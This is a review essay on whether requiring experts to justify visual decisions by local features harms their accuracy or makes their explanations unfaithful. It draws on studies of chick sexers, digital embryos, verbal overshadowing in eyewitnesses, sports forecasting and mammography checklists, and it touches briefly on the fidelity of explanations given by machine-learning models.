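# Asking experts to justify decisions by local features: effects on their accuracy and the fidelity of the explanations

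## The question and the experiment that raised it

People who classify things by eye for a living often reach a judgement before they can give a reason for it. Radiologists are the usual example. Chick sexers, who sort day-old chicks into male and female at hatcheries, are an extreme one. *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) reports that they sort as many as 1,000 birds an hour with over 98% accuracy, looking at each for about half a second. According to *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002), they often claim to have no idea how they decide and say they simply see a male or a female.

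Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) point out in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that physicians, judges and forensic scientists are expected to be able to give a rationale for their judgements. When the judgement is visual, the natural rationale is to point to a detail, such as a spot or a notch. Researchers have studied, in both human experts and machine-learning models, whether having to point to details changes how often the expert is right and whether the details named are the ones the decision was based on.

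Chick sexers can point to a local detail that distinguishes males from females. Biederman and Shiffrar asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, to circle the critical area on 18 pictures of chick genitalia. They then worked out themselves what differed there. A bead about the size of a pinhead bulges outward in males and is flat or concave in females. After novices spent about a minute reading instructions that described the bead, their accuracy on the 18 pictures rose from 60.5% to 84%. Sixteen other novices, who took the test twice without the instructions, went from 59.0% to 54.1%. Five professionals scored 72% on the same pictures, which included many rare and difficult types. The instructed novices also began to miss the pictures that the professionals missed, and the picture-by-picture correlation between the two groups rose from .21 to .82.

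This is good evidence that one small part carries most of the information in those pictures. It is weaker evidence that the professional sexers were using that part, since two groups can misjudge the same ambiguous picture for different reasons. The sexers said they looked at the bead, but they also said they matched each bird to remembered "types". One sexer counted 45 types for each sex.

### Two meanings of "local"

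The bead is a local feature, a property of one bounded part of the thing being judged. A global feature is a property of the whole, or of relations among its parts. On a pair of mammograms, a single bright speck would be local, while a difference in overall texture between the left breast and the right would be global, and marking it would require circling both images.

Machine-learning researchers use "local" and "global" in a different sense. According to Phillips and colleagues, a local explanation accounts for a single decision (or a small set of them), and a global explanation describes the model as a whole. LIME, a common tool for local explanations, divides an image into patches, blacks out various combinations of them, and runs the model on each altered image. It then fits a simple model to the outputs to show how much each patch counted in that one decision.

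An explanation can be local in one sense but not the other. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) trained image classifiers on pictures of clothing with planted misleading cues. One version had a coloured square in the upper-left corner, and another had a colour cast over the whole image. For both versions, an explanation of why the model called one particular picture a shirt is "local" in the machine-learning sense, even though the colour cast is a global feature.

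Confusing the two meanings of "local" can lead to misreading the evidence. In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) analysed the choices of 242 online participants who judged loan or job applications with an AI system's advice. When the advice was correct, "local" explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by a factor of 1.46 compared with summaries of the whole model. But each application was a table row with entries such as income and credit history, so the result concerns explaining one case rather than the model in general. It is not evidence about whether a particular spot is a better reason than an overall impression. "Per-case explanation" is a clearer name for the machine-learning kind, because "local" can then refer only to features.

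### How to score a decision and an explanation

Percent correct is a slightly clumsy measure of expertise, because it mixes the ability to tell two categories apart with a readiness to favour one of the answers. Psychologists often use d′ ("d-prime") instead. Suppose each item gives the observer some amount of evidence for category P, and that the amounts form one bell curve for true Ps and another, equally wide, for true Qs. Then d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. Experimenters estimate it from two rates:

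d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

A hit is calling a P a P, and a false alarm is calling a Q a P. The measure d′ is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z turns a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve. An observer at chance has a d′ of 0. An observer with 80% hits and 20% false alarms has a d′ of 0.84 − (−0.84), or 1.68. A second observer with 95% hits and 48% false alarms tells Ps from Qs about as well, with a d′ of about 1.69, but says "P" too often. With equal numbers of Ps and Qs, this lowers the share of correct answers from 80% to about 74%.

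When observers or models give graded scores instead of yes-or-no answers, researchers often report the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, a d′ of 1.68 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.88.

Explanations need to be scored separately from decisions. Phillips and colleagues distinguish the accuracy of a decision from the accuracy of its explanation, and note that people can be highly accurate at a task yet unable to describe how they decide. The accuracy of an explanation is more commonly called fidelity, or faithfulness, and is the degree to which the explanation identifies what the decision depended on. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to its reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully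 Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers often confuse fidelity with plausibility, and that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on it.

Dembinsky and colleagues deliberately made models' explanations look much better while changing the models rather little. Some of their training methods pushed a model's explanations toward the garment and away from the planted cue, which raised the share of importance falling on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average. Accuracy once the cue stopped being informative rose by at most 1.6 points on average, and neither gain reliably went with higher fidelity.

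An explanation is useful if the recipient does something better with it than without it. A useful explanation need not be faithful, as an example from Jacovi and Goldberg shows. In their example, a system highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their own accuracy would rise, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decides.

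*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) links usefulness and fidelity more closely. It proposes that an explanation is faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. This avoids part of the counterexample, because the observer has to predict the model's output rather than the right answer, and random words would not help with that. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats all such tests as proxies, whose conclusions can vary with the task and the model. Fidelity is harder to test in human experts, because a radiologist can't reread an image with one region deleted and no memory of the first reading.

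### The digital-embryo experiment

Hegdé and Bart (2018), in *Making Expert Decisions Easier to Fathom*, applied these ideas to human experts in a controlled setting. They wanted to observe the experts' whole training, so they trained 13 adult volunteers to be experts on a set of objects that nobody had seen before.

The objects were "digital embryos", grey, untextured 3-D shapes. *Large-scale multimodal fMRI dataset of visual and haptic 3D object category learning* describes how software grows such a shape from a regular 20-sided solid by simulating cell division, growth and movement. Hegdé and Bart generated 400 embryos at random, each defined by 1,474 surface points, and ran a principal components analysis, which finds the main independent directions in which a collection of shapes varies. They built two categories, P and Q, as overlapping distributions of shapes that differed along the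 second and third of these directions. They chose these directions because the resulting differences were subtle. Moving along one such direction usually shifts points all over a shape, so the difference between P and Q was probably at least partly global, though none of the experiments measured which visible regions distinguished the categories.

On each trial, participants saw an unlabelled embryo between one labelled P and one labelled Q, and had unlimited time to classify it. During training, the correct label appeared after each answer, but nobody told participants what to look for. Hegdé and Bart call this kind of training weakly guided learning and compare it to how radiologists learn from labelled cases. Training continued until a participant completed three consecutive blocks of 40 trials with a d′ of at least 1.68. This took 19 blocks on average, or about 760 trials, over about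 16 days. Participants began at chance, and all performed significantly above it after training.

After committing to each answer, the trained experts had to write down why they had given it, at any length, and rate from 0 to 100 how fully the explanation accounted for the decision. They could reuse earlier explanations, because retyping them had tired people in pilot runs. The instructions said that a good explanation should let someone who had never met the categories do the task from the explanation alone. This asked for useful explanations, so an expert who followed it would name whatever a beginner could most easily find, whether or not it had played any part in the decision.

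Other participants then received the experts' trials, with the same three embryos on screen. They saw the expert's decision, the explanation, both or neither.

| What naive recipients received, believing it came from an expert | How they classified the embryo |
|---|---|
| Neither decision nor explanation | At chance |
| Explanation only | Significantly above chance |
| Decision only | Better still |
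| Decision and explanation | No further improvement |

The explanations carried some information, but the decision alone helped at least as much. Hegdé and Bart suspect that recipients who had an expert's decision adopted it to avoid the work of applying the reasons. The same recipients fell back to chance, whatever they received, when the experimenters told them that the same material came from novices. Recipients who had trained on the task gained nothing from either kind of help, but they were already close to their ceiling.

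But copying explained only part of the recipients' performance. In a further test, the experimenters shuffled the decisions so that they no longer matched the explanations. Recipients did worse than with intact material but stayed above chance. They dropped to chance only when the experimenters also scrambled the category labels on the two sample embryos. Recipients therefore seem to have checked the explanation against the pictures at least some of the time.

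Neither the experts nor the recipients could tell good explanations from bad ones. The experts' ratings of their own explanations were not significantly related to how well recipients did with them. Of the ten explanations that Hegdé and Bart print as examples, the most effective led recipients to the right answer 77.7% of the time, but it had the lowest rating from its writer, 52. Another expert gave a rating of 99 to an explanation that led to 2.5% correct answers. Recipients rated the same explanation higher when they thought an expert had written it.

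### Did local explanations really work better?

Hegdé and Bart report in their abstract that explanations pointing to a localised region helped recipients much more than explanations in terms of global features. This is the most important finding here, and they base their practical advice on it, suggesting that experts could perhaps learn to explain themselves by pointing to specific regions. The evidence for the finding is thin. They report statistical tests for most of their other results but none for this one, which rests on the ten printed examples, five effective and five ineffective, that they selected as representative.

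All five effective explanations concern the neck of the embryo, mostly its shading. Three of the five ineffective ones are global ("P is smooth, dark and curvy" is typical), but the other two are local, one about a groove and one about a "nerve tail". The comparison is also confounded by the expert's accuracy, because every effective explanation accompanied a correct decision, while three of the five ineffective ones accompanied a wrong decision. A recipient who understood and followed the reasons for a wrong decision would get the answer wrong, so the explanation would count as ineffective even though it had conveyed the expert's reasoning. Without those three, only two ineffective explanations remain, one local and one global.

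The effective explanations also look odd as accounts of how the experts decided. One expert wrote that the right side of the neck is dark for P and light for Q, while another wrote that P has lighter shading around the neck than Q. Both had classified their embryo correctly, and both explanations helped. The sample embryos changed from trial to trial, so each statement may have been true of the shapes on the screen at the time. But in that case neck shading is unlikely to be a stable mark of the category, and it is harder to believe that the experts had spent 760 trials learning a rule about it.

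The groups were also very small. Four naive recipients supplied the results in the table above, and three trained recipients supplied the comparison with experts. With so few people, a null result is weak evidence that there was no effect, and the positive results need repeating with other people and other objects. Hegdé and Bart say that the findings may be specific to digital embryos, which the participants had no vocabulary to describe. An expert might know which feature they used even if they cannot describe it.

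### The warning

Hegdé and Bart suggest that experts might learn to give more local explanations. But they caution that if global features are a more reliable guide to the right answer, asking an expert to focus on local ones may lower the expert's accuracy, make the explanation misleading, or both. They think the risk is greater for people than for machines, because engineers who make a system worse while improving its explanations can restore the earlier version.

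Asking experts to cite a local feature can make their decisions less accurate or their explanations false, depending on how they respond. An expert who looks for a nameable detail while deciding, and gives it more weight than before, becomes less accurate but explains the decision faithfully, since the detail did drive it. An expert who still judges by the whole and picks out a detail afterwards stays as accurate as before but gives a false explanation. An expert who shifts only partly towards relying on the detail loses some accuracy and gives a partly false explanation.

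How much accuracy is at stake depends on the cue weights, meaning how much each piece of evidence counts in the decision. If an observer adds up a global and a local cue with independent, equal noise, the combined sensitivity is

d′ = (w_G · d′_G + w_L · d′_L) / √(w_G² + w_L²)

where each w is a weight. Take, purely as an illustration, a global cue worth a d′ of 2 and a local cue worth 1. The best weighting counts the global cue double and gives a d′ of 2.24, or about 87% correct for an unbiased observer. Equal weights give 2.12, about 86%. Counting the local cue double gives 1.79, about 81%, and ignoring the global cue altogether gives 1, about 69%. A mild nudge toward local features would be nearly free on these numbers, and hard to detect in a small experiment, whereas a strict demand to decide by them would be expensive. If the local cue were the better one, as the bead seems to be for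 chicks, the same nudge could make an inexpert observer more accurate.

Hegdé and Bart did not test any of this, so the warning is a conditional hypothesis. Their experts explained their decisions freely, and no condition required them to use local features. Hegdé and Bart also report no comparison of the experts' accuracy with and without explaining, although the same people had done nearly the same task without explanations at the end of training. That comparison would have been imperfect because the task with explanations always came second, and the experts explained each decision after making it, so explaining could affect only later trials.

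The first half of the warning, about accuracy, raises a dispute over how putting a perception into words affects it. Work on verbal overshadowing, a fall in recognition or judgement after people describe something they had perceived without words, gives reason to expect harm. Others hold that experts become more accurate when they rate a fixed list of features one at a time. The warning also applies only if experts rely on global features, and they may do so less than they think. For radiologists, much of that argument is about the gist signal, the rating they give an image after seeing it for about half a second. The second half of the warning is about fidelity. In people that is a dispute over introspection, and in models it is largely one over attribution maps, which assign each part of an input a share of the model's output. Models also allow a direct test of how much accuracy is lost,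 because an engineer can build one that uses only local features and count the extra errors. When a model marks suspicious spots on an image for an expert to consider, the disagreement is over whether the marks help the expert or draw attention away from the rest of the image.

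## The view that giving reasons makes experts less accurate

People can recognise far more than they can describe. Most people could pick a colleague out of a crowd, but few could describe the colleague's face well enough for a stranger to do it. Schooler (2002), in *Verbalization Produces a Transfer Inappropriate Processing Shift*, argues that because of this gap, describing something can make later judgements less accurate. People recognise a face mainly by how its parts fit together, which they have few words to describe. When they have to describe the face, they focus on parts they can name, such as the nose and the eyebrows, and they keep attending to those parts afterwards, so they base their next judgement on poorer evidence.

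Visual experts seem most at risk. Someone who learns from labelled examples, as Hegdé and Bart's volunteers did, can become very good at seeing a difference without learning words for it. On this view, asking such an expert for reasons changes the judgement the reasons were supposed to explain.

### The bank-robbery experiment and its replication

The best-known evidence comes from eyewitness memory. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990) showed people a video of a simulated bank robbery. Half then wrote a description of the robber while the other half did an unrelated writing task, and all of them tried to find him in a photo lineup. Those who had described him were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out, an effect known as verbal overshadowing. The 1990 paper also reported the effect for colours, and *Why do words hurt?* (Chin and Schooler, 2008) lists later reports of it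 for voices, music, abstract figures, wines and mushrooms.

Later estimates of the effect on faces were smaller. A 2001 meta-analysis by Meissner and Brigham estimated the loss at about 12 points, and some of its studies found no effect or an improvement. Even 12 points may have been too high, because this literature contained more significant results than such small samples should have produced, which suggests that null results went unpublished.

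Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014) therefore repeated the experiment in 31 laboratories for a *Registered Replication Report*, a format in which each laboratory commits to its plan before collecting data. Students aged 18 to 25 watched the original 44-second video. One group spent five minutes describing the robber, with instructions to cover "all of his different facial features", which is a request for local features. The other group listed countries and their capitals. Everyone also spent 20 minutes on a crossword. The lineup had eight faces and always included the robber, but students could answer "not present".

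The organisers had meant to put the crossword before the description, as in the first of the 1990 experiments, but the protocol put the description first. A laboratory noticed the mistake before anyone had analysed the data, and 22 of the teams then reran the study in the intended order.

| Order of tasks | Laboratories | Loss in 1990 | Loss in the replication (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video, description, crossword, lineup | 31 | 22 points | 4.0 points (0.9 to 7.2) |
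| Video, crossword, description, lineup | 22 | 25 points | 16.3 points (12.1 to 20.5) |

So the harm is real, at least for this video and lineup. All 22 laboratories that used the second order found a loss, ranging from 10.6 to 29.0 points. With the first order, no single laboratory could distinguish its result from zero, and Alogna and colleagues found the 4-point loss only by pooling the data. They add that even a study with nearly 200 people in each group could not reliably detect a loss of that size. A null result from a few dozen professionals would therefore not rule out a small harm.

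The reason the order mattered so much is less clear, because moving the description changes both the delay between seeing the robber and describing him and the delay between describing him and facing the lineup. If the second delay matters, describing the robber days before a lineup should do little harm, but if the first matters, most witnesses are at risk, since they rarely describe anyone immediately. An expert who writes down reasons while the image is still on the screen and then decides has almost no delay of either kind, a combination that neither version of the experiment tested.

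### Three explanations of the harm

Whether the result carries over to experts depends on what causes it. Chin and Schooler review three explanations.

Schooler and Engstler-Schooler originally proposed that describing a face creates a verbal memory that is cruder than the visual one and may contain mistakes. At the lineup, the witness then compares the photographs with the verbal memory instead of the visual one. Some experiments support this. Meissner, Brigham and Kelley (2001) found that describing a face clearly harmed recognition when people had to fill 25 lines, guessing if necessary, but not when they could write less. Finger and Pezdek found that a long, detailed interview produced more incorrect details, which were associated with poorer recognition. But several other studies found no relation between how good a description was and how well its writer recognised the face.

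A more serious problem for this idea is that describing one face can impair recognition of a different one. Dodson, Johnson and Schooler (1997) showed people a man's face and a woman's face and had them describe only one. Recognition of both suffered, even though people are unlikely to mistake a description of a woman for a memory of a man. In experiments by Brown and Lloyd-Jones, people saw about a dozen faces and described only the last, and they were then worse at recognizing the earlier faces too.

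Schooler now favors the explanation that describing a face changes how people look at faces afterward. On this account, people first take in the face as a whole, but describing it makes them examine it part by part. They keep doing this at the lineup, searching the photographs for matching parts even though they stored an overall impression. Such a habit would also affect recognition of faces that nobody had described. It would also explain why only some memories suffer. Describing the robber's face impaired memory for his face, but recounting what he said did not impair memory for his words. Describing a map impaired memory for straight-line distances but not for routes, which are easy to put into words ("left at the house"). Describing a face's personality instead of its features did not impair memory for the face.

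If the harm comes from a habit of looking at parts, it should occur even without a verbal description. Macrae and Lewis (2002) tested this with the original robbery video, but instead of asking people to describe the robber, they showed them large letters made of small ones, such as a big S made of little Js. People who reported the small letters later identified the robber less often than people who had read an unrelated text, while people who reported the large letters identified him more often. Finger (2002) found that listening to music or working through a maze after describing a face completely removed the harm.

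I find this the most persuasive part of the case, though there are gaps in it.

Schooler concedes that a letter task and a description could cause similar harm in different ways. Chin and Schooler add that hardly anyone had looked for the shift itself, which an experimenter could do by showing people such letters straight after a description and recording whether they notice the small ones first. The crossword in the replication is also a problem because it is full of words, so if people recovered while doing it, the passing of time was probably the reason.

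The third explanation is that describing a face makes people more cautious. Someone who has just struggled to describe a face may doubt their memory of it and become less willing to choose anyone from a lineup. In that case, they can still tell the culprit from the others as well as before, so d′ is unchanged. Clare and Lewandowsky (2004) found two results that fit this explanation. When the culprit was missing from the lineup, people who had given a description did better than people who hadn't, because they more often rejected everyone. When people had to choose somebody, describing the face no longer reduced their accuracy.

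The replication is also consistent with describing a face making people more cautious. Among people who failed to pick the robber, those who had described him were more likely to answer "not present" instead of accusing somebody else. False accusations made up a smaller share of their errors, by 11.5 percentage points in one order and 15.5 in the other. But the robber was in every lineup, so Alogna and colleagues could not separate caution from a weaker memory. Caution also can't explain all of the harm. Other researchers have found harm when people had to choose someone, and Brown and Lloyd-Jones, who could measure the two separately, found a loss of discrimination rather than a change in willingness to say yes.

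| Explanation | Would an undescribed face suffer? | Could a wordless task do the same? | Would the harm remain if people had to choose someone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description replaces the memory | No | No | Yes |
| Attention shifts from the whole to the parts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The observer becomes more cautious | Possibly | Possibly | No |
| Experimental results | Yes, in several studies | Yes, in Macrae and Lewis's study | In some studies but not in others |

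Chin and Schooler expect different mechanisms to operate in different situations, and the difference matters in practice for experts. If a radiologist's description of an image competes with the memory of it, the radiologist can look at the image again. If the radiologist has only become more cautious, they will flag fewer cases but will be no worse at telling healthy from diseased, and a hospital could correct for that by adjusting the threshold. A shift from reading the image as a whole to reading its parts is more worrying, because it could make the radiologist worse at reading an image that is still on the screen, and possibly the next one too.

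### Evidence from skilled people

If describing what they see makes people less accurate because their perceptual skill exceeds their vocabulary, it should hurt skilled people more than unskilled ones. Fallshore and Schooler (1995), in *Verbal vulnerability of perceptual expertise*, tested this with face recognition, because people usually have more practice with faces of their own race. In the first of three experiments, describing a face impaired White participants' recognition of White faces but not of African American faces.

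In the second experiment, judges tried to identify the faces from the descriptions alone. For African American faces, the participants whose descriptions worked well for the judges had also recognised the faces better themselves. There was no such relation for White faces. This suggests that the participants recognised the less familiar faces partly by features they could name, and the familiar ones by something their descriptions left out. The third experiment repeated the comparison and added upside-down test faces, in which it is harder to see how the parts fit together. The difference between the races was smaller for those faces. Together, the three results favour the explanation in terms of wholes and parts, although the "experts" were ordinary people looking at faces.

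Kristin Flegal and Michael Anderson (2008) found a similar pattern in golf. According to Live Science's *Golf Tip*, 80 golfers practised a putt until they had sunk it three times in a row. One group then spent five minutes describing what they had done, while the other did an unrelated verbal task. When they tried the putt again, the golfers who had described it needed twice as many attempts to get back to the same standard. Times Higher Education reports that describing the putt reduced the better golfers to the level of novices. The less skilled golfers showed no such effect.

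Anderson was surprised that describing a putt harmed the golfers' later putting even when they gave the description after they had finished, because the familiar problem is that thinking about a stroke while making it can spoil it. This matters for experts who justify each decision after making it, since they may carry the effect into the next case. However, the better golfers had only intermediate skill, and a putt is a movement rather than a judgement. Flegal and Anderson suggest that memory for facts competes with memory for how to do things, which may have little to do with how a radiologist sees a shadow. Both the golf and the face results may also simply reflect that less skilled people start from a lower level and have less room to get worse.

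Sports prediction is closer to the question in one respect, because the participants gave reasons for a decision instead of describing something. Halberstadt and Levine (1999) asked self-described basketball experts to predict the eight games in one round of the US college tournament, in 1995 and again in 1996. According to the statistics magazine Significance, people who had to analyse each game and list three reasons were right 65.2% of the time, while people who had to go with their gut and avoid analysis were right 70.4% of the time. The difference was statistically significant but amounts to less than half a game in eight. Both groups had special instructions, so either set of instructions could have caused it. Following the betting market would have given the right answer 78.1% of the time.

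Halberstadt and Levine suggest that listing reasons brings specific facts about the teams to mind, which then override the teams' overall records. On this account, people give a weak cue more weight because they have just written it down. Giving reasons would then make their predictions less accurate, but difficulty putting knowledge into words would not be the cause, since a team's record is as easy to state as any other fact about it.

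It is also doubtful that the effect exists. *No Evidence That Reasoned Analysis Impairs the Accuracy of (or Confidence in) Sports Forecasts* (Langbehn, 2023) reports five experiments, and people did not forecast better by gut feeling in any of them. Langbehn concludes that the benefits of gut feeling may be limited to subjective judgements. The basketball result is weak support for the view because it is a single positive result, based on sixteen games, and these five experiments outweigh it.

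Thinking about details may make predictions less accurate even if listing reasons does not. Kelly (2015), in *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse*, collected 415,960 predictions about 724 professional games from 10,895 people in 19 experiments, and found that predicting details of a game made some other predictions about it worse. This might differ from Langbehn's finding of no harm because people who choose their own reasons can pick good ones, such as the team's record, whereas Kelly's participants had to think about whatever details they were predicting. In Singleton, Reade and Brown's *Going with your Gut*, 150 people forecast all 380 matches of an English football season without having to justify their forecasts, and the forecasts they revised before kick-off tended to get worse. This result is about revising forecasts rather than giving reasons for them.

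### How far the evidence applies to experts at work

In most of these experiments, unlike in expert work, people judge something they can no longer see, such as a robber's face. A radiologist can check a poor description against the mammogram on the screen, so the description can't replace the image, and one of the three mechanisms largely doesn't apply. The lineup results alone can't show that the other two would still reduce accuracy.

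Describing is also different from justifying, because a witness who describes a robber tries to include everything, whereas an expert who justifies a diagnosis has to select the features that support it. Schooler and his co-authors did study reasons in two other experiments, which did not test recognition. Wilson and Schooler (1991) had people taste strawberry jams, and those who listed and analysed their reasons for liking or disliking each jam agreed less with a magazine's panel of expert tasters than those who did not. The participants were not experts, and agreement with a panel is a debatable standard of accuracy for a matter of taste.

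The other experiment comes closer to measuring d′. Sieck, Quinn and Schooler (1999) had people rate how well stories matched as analogies. Some matches were real analogies, and others shared only surface details such as names and places. People who listed reasons rated all the matches higher and were worse at telling the real analogies from the superficial ones. So asking for reasons can reduce discrimination, and here it did so by leading people to give surface details too much weight. But the participants had no relevant expertise.

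Another difference is that an expert may make hundreds of similar decisions in a week, and Chin and Schooler acknowledge that verbal overshadowing often weakens, disappears or even reverses over repeated trials. Brown and Lloyd-Jones (2005) also found that describing faces made people better at telling them apart under some conditions. In later experiments of this kind, where people described each face as they studied it, describing isolated features helped, as did describing the whole face, so naming parts does not always damage perception.

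The study closest to the original worry, *Using Comprehensive Feature Lists to Bias Medical Diagnosis* (Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman, 2004), used real clinicians and real diagnoses. The researchers started from the observation that clinicians usually mention fewer features of a case than they later agree are present. They wrote complete and accurate descriptions of photographs from dermatology and internal medicine. Clinicians with varying experience diagnosed each case from the description alone, then saw the photograph. The experienced clinicians diagnosed the photographs less accurately than a comparison group that had worked from the photographs from the start.

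This is good evidence that true statements about local features can make an experienced clinician less accurate, even with the picture in front of them. A full list may lead clinicians to give weight to details they would rightly have ignored. But the clinicians did not choose the features or offer them as reasons. They had also committed to a diagnosis before seeing the photograph, and may simply have been reluctant to abandon it. A group that made an early diagnosis from a short description would have helped to separate the effect of the feature list from the effect of committing early.

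An earlier dermatology study by Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman conflicts with this view. Twelve medical students who had not yet begun clinical training did better when they relied on similarity to cases they had seen before, especially with atypical cases, whereas more experienced residents did better when they analyzed the case. If skill made people vulnerable to analysis, it should have made the residents less accurate. However, the residents were doing their own analysis and could choose which features to attend to, which a clinician reading someone else's complete list of features could not.

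## The view that rating features one by one makes experts more accurate

The residents in that dermatology study did better when they analysed the case, which fits the opposite view, that giving reasons makes experts more accurate. On this view, experts who rely on an unaided impression tend to overlook some of the evidence and weigh the rest differently from one case to the next. Rating a fixed list of features one at a time should correct both faults, because it is hard to skip an item that needs a rating, and the ratings can be used to work out how much each feature ought to count.

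### Thinking aloud and explaining

The psychologists Ericsson and Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the effect of talking about a task depends on what people have to report. In their model, people can report only what is in short-term memory, which holds the few things they are attending to at that moment. At Level 1, the information is already in words, such as the digits in a sum, and saying it aloud takes almost no extra effort. At Level 2, it is in another form, such as a mental image, and putting it into words takes a little time but doesn't change the train of thought. At Level 3, people have to pick out or work out something they would not otherwise have attended to. Asking for reasons is Level 3, because to explain themselves people have to think about more than the task requires.

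Explaining a calculation is a different task from thinking aloud while doing it, because the explainer must arrange the steps for a listener. Someone thinking aloud while multiplying 24 by 36 mutters "carry the 2" and "one forty four".

For visual experts, thinking aloud is very different from giving reasons. In Ericsson and Simon's model, recognising something familiar takes perhaps a tenth of a second and leaves no intermediate steps in short-term memory. Heavily practised skills stop leaving them too. A radiologist who thinks aloud may therefore have little to report except the verdict. If someone asks why, the radiologist has to look again and find something to say. So Ericsson and Simon agree with Schooler that asking for reasons changes what people attend to, but they disagree about the usual result. In *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998), they write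 that explaining mostly improves performance. People who have to explain themselves adopt more orderly and rigorous methods, because such methods are easier to communicate.

Fox, Ericsson and Best tested these claims in a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Each study compared people who talked while they worked with people who worked in silence. Thinking aloud made no difference to performance (r = –.03, where 0 means no effect), even after the researchers accounted for whether the task was mainly visual. People who had to describe or explain what they were doing did better than the silent groups. All kinds of talking tended to make people slower. Since thinking aloud did so without improving performance, extra time alone probably doesn't account for the benefit of explaining.

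This is strong evidence against any general rule that giving reasons makes people perform worse. It is weaker evidence about radiologists, because giving reasons can help on average across many tasks and still hurt performance on some. Orderly methods help when a task has steps that a person can put in order, and it isn't obvious that seeing a shadow on a mammogram involves such steps.

### How the mammography checklist worked

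Between 1988 and 1992, Getty, Swets, D'Orsi and their colleagues tried the idea on practising radiologists. They built two aids, a checklist with a rating scale for each feature and a computer program that turned the ratings into a probability of cancer. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) describe how they did it in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*.

The researchers began by collecting every feature that might matter, from the literature and from watching and interviewing specialists. Then they looked for features the specialists used, or could use, but had not mentioned. They showed specialists pairs of images and asked them to rate how alike each pair looked on a ten-point scale. Multidimensional scaling turned these ratings into a map with similar images close together, much as one could reconstruct a map of the United States from the distances between state capitals.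 The researchers lined up the images along each axis of the map and asked the specialists what changed from one end to the other. If the specialists named the feature consistently and thought it useful, the researchers added it to the list of candidates.

This partly answers the worry that experts notice more than they can describe. In a related study of diaphanography, an experimental method that shines light through the breast, 9 of the 17 features in the final program came from the map. The specialists had not mentioned these nine in interviews but could name them once they saw the images in order.

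Interviews and maps together produced between 30 and 70 candidate features, depending on the study. A panel of radiologists agreed on names for them and chose sample images to mark points on the rating scales. Several radiologists then rated every candidate on a hundred or more images for which the researchers already knew the diagnosis, usually from tissue tests. A statistical analysis kept the combination of features that best separated cancers from harmless lesions, typically about a dozen, and gave each feature a weight.

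The program multiplies each rating by its weight and adds up the results. In logistic regression, the method the group later adopted, the estimated probability of cancer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

where each x is a rating and each b a weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that b₀ is −3, that an irregular outline has a weight of 0.4 and that clustered specks have a weight of 0.2. Ratings of 6 for the outline and 3 for the specks give a sum of 0 and a probability of 50%. If the outline rates 8 instead, the probability is 69%. The analysis chooses all the weights together, so that two features that usually appear together don't count twice.

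### What the radiologists gained

In the 1988 study, six specialists supplied the ratings for 100 training cases, and general radiologists from community hospitals read 118 different cases. The generalists first read these as usual. Months later they read them again, this time rating every feature on the checklist and seeing the program's estimate before giving their own opinion. Their AUC rose from .81 to .87 (d′ from roughly 1.2 to 1.6), and their hit rate at a 20% false-alarm rate rose from 67% to 80%. The specialists also reached an AUC of .87 when they used the checklist, but on different cases.

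D'Orsi, Getty and Swets (1992) report a second test with a new checklist, which drew on interviews with five experts and their ratings of 150 mammograms. Six other radiologists read a separate set of cases without the aids and later with them. With the aids, sensitivity (the hit rate) rose by about 0.05 at a specificity (the share of cancer-free cases correctly cleared) of 0.85, and specificity rose by about the same amount at a sensitivity of 0.85. On the more difficult cases, the gain was about 0.15.

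Swets, Dawes and Monahan give AUCs for what appear to be the same readings. The AUC rose from .60, not far above chance, to .72 on the 56 hardest of 146 cases, but by only .02 on the whole set. Swets, Getty and Pickett (1991), in *Enhancing and evaluating diagnostic accuracy*, draw the general lesson that comparisons of diagnostic methods can mislead if they ignore how hard the cases were. Focusing on hard cases can also exaggerate the gain. If researchers call a case hard because people misread it the first time, some of the improvement on the second reading will be regression to the mean.

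The radiologists in these tests got the checklist and the program's estimate together, so the improvement can't be credited to rating features one by one alone. In the 1988 study, the program had an AUC of .85 when it worked alone from the generalists' own ratings. Two thirds of the gain was therefore available from the ratings without any final opinion from the radiologist. The study does not show whether the ratings were better evidence than an ordinary reading, because the checklist made the generalists look at everything, or whether the program combined the same evidence better.

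A later study of prostate scans comes closer. Five specialists rated every feature on a checklist and, in the same reading, estimated the probability that the cancer had spread. Their estimates had an AUC of .79, while a program that used a weighted sum of their ratings had an AUC of .87. The program therefore used the information better than the specialists did, even though they had just rated every feature. Its AUC is somewhat inflated if it was tested on the cases that had supplied its weights, but Swets, Dawes and Monahan put the usual loss on proper testing at two or three percent, which would leave most of the gap. This suggests that a large part of the benefit comes from the weighting, which an expert who only lists features in a report doesn't get.

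However, the aided generalists in 1988 did slightly better than the program alone (.87 against .85), a statistically significant difference. They seem to have added something that was not in their ratings. If so, filling in the checklist did not stop them from using the rest of the image.

Another problem is that the radiologists always did the unaided reading first. After several months they are unlikely to have remembered individual mammograms, but they may have become better at reading mammograms in general, become more used to the test, or taken more care the second time. Having half of them start with the aids would have dealt with this. The radiologists improved much more on the hard cases than on the easy ones, which is some reassurance because general practice would not obviously have that effect, but it isn't a substitute for varying the order.

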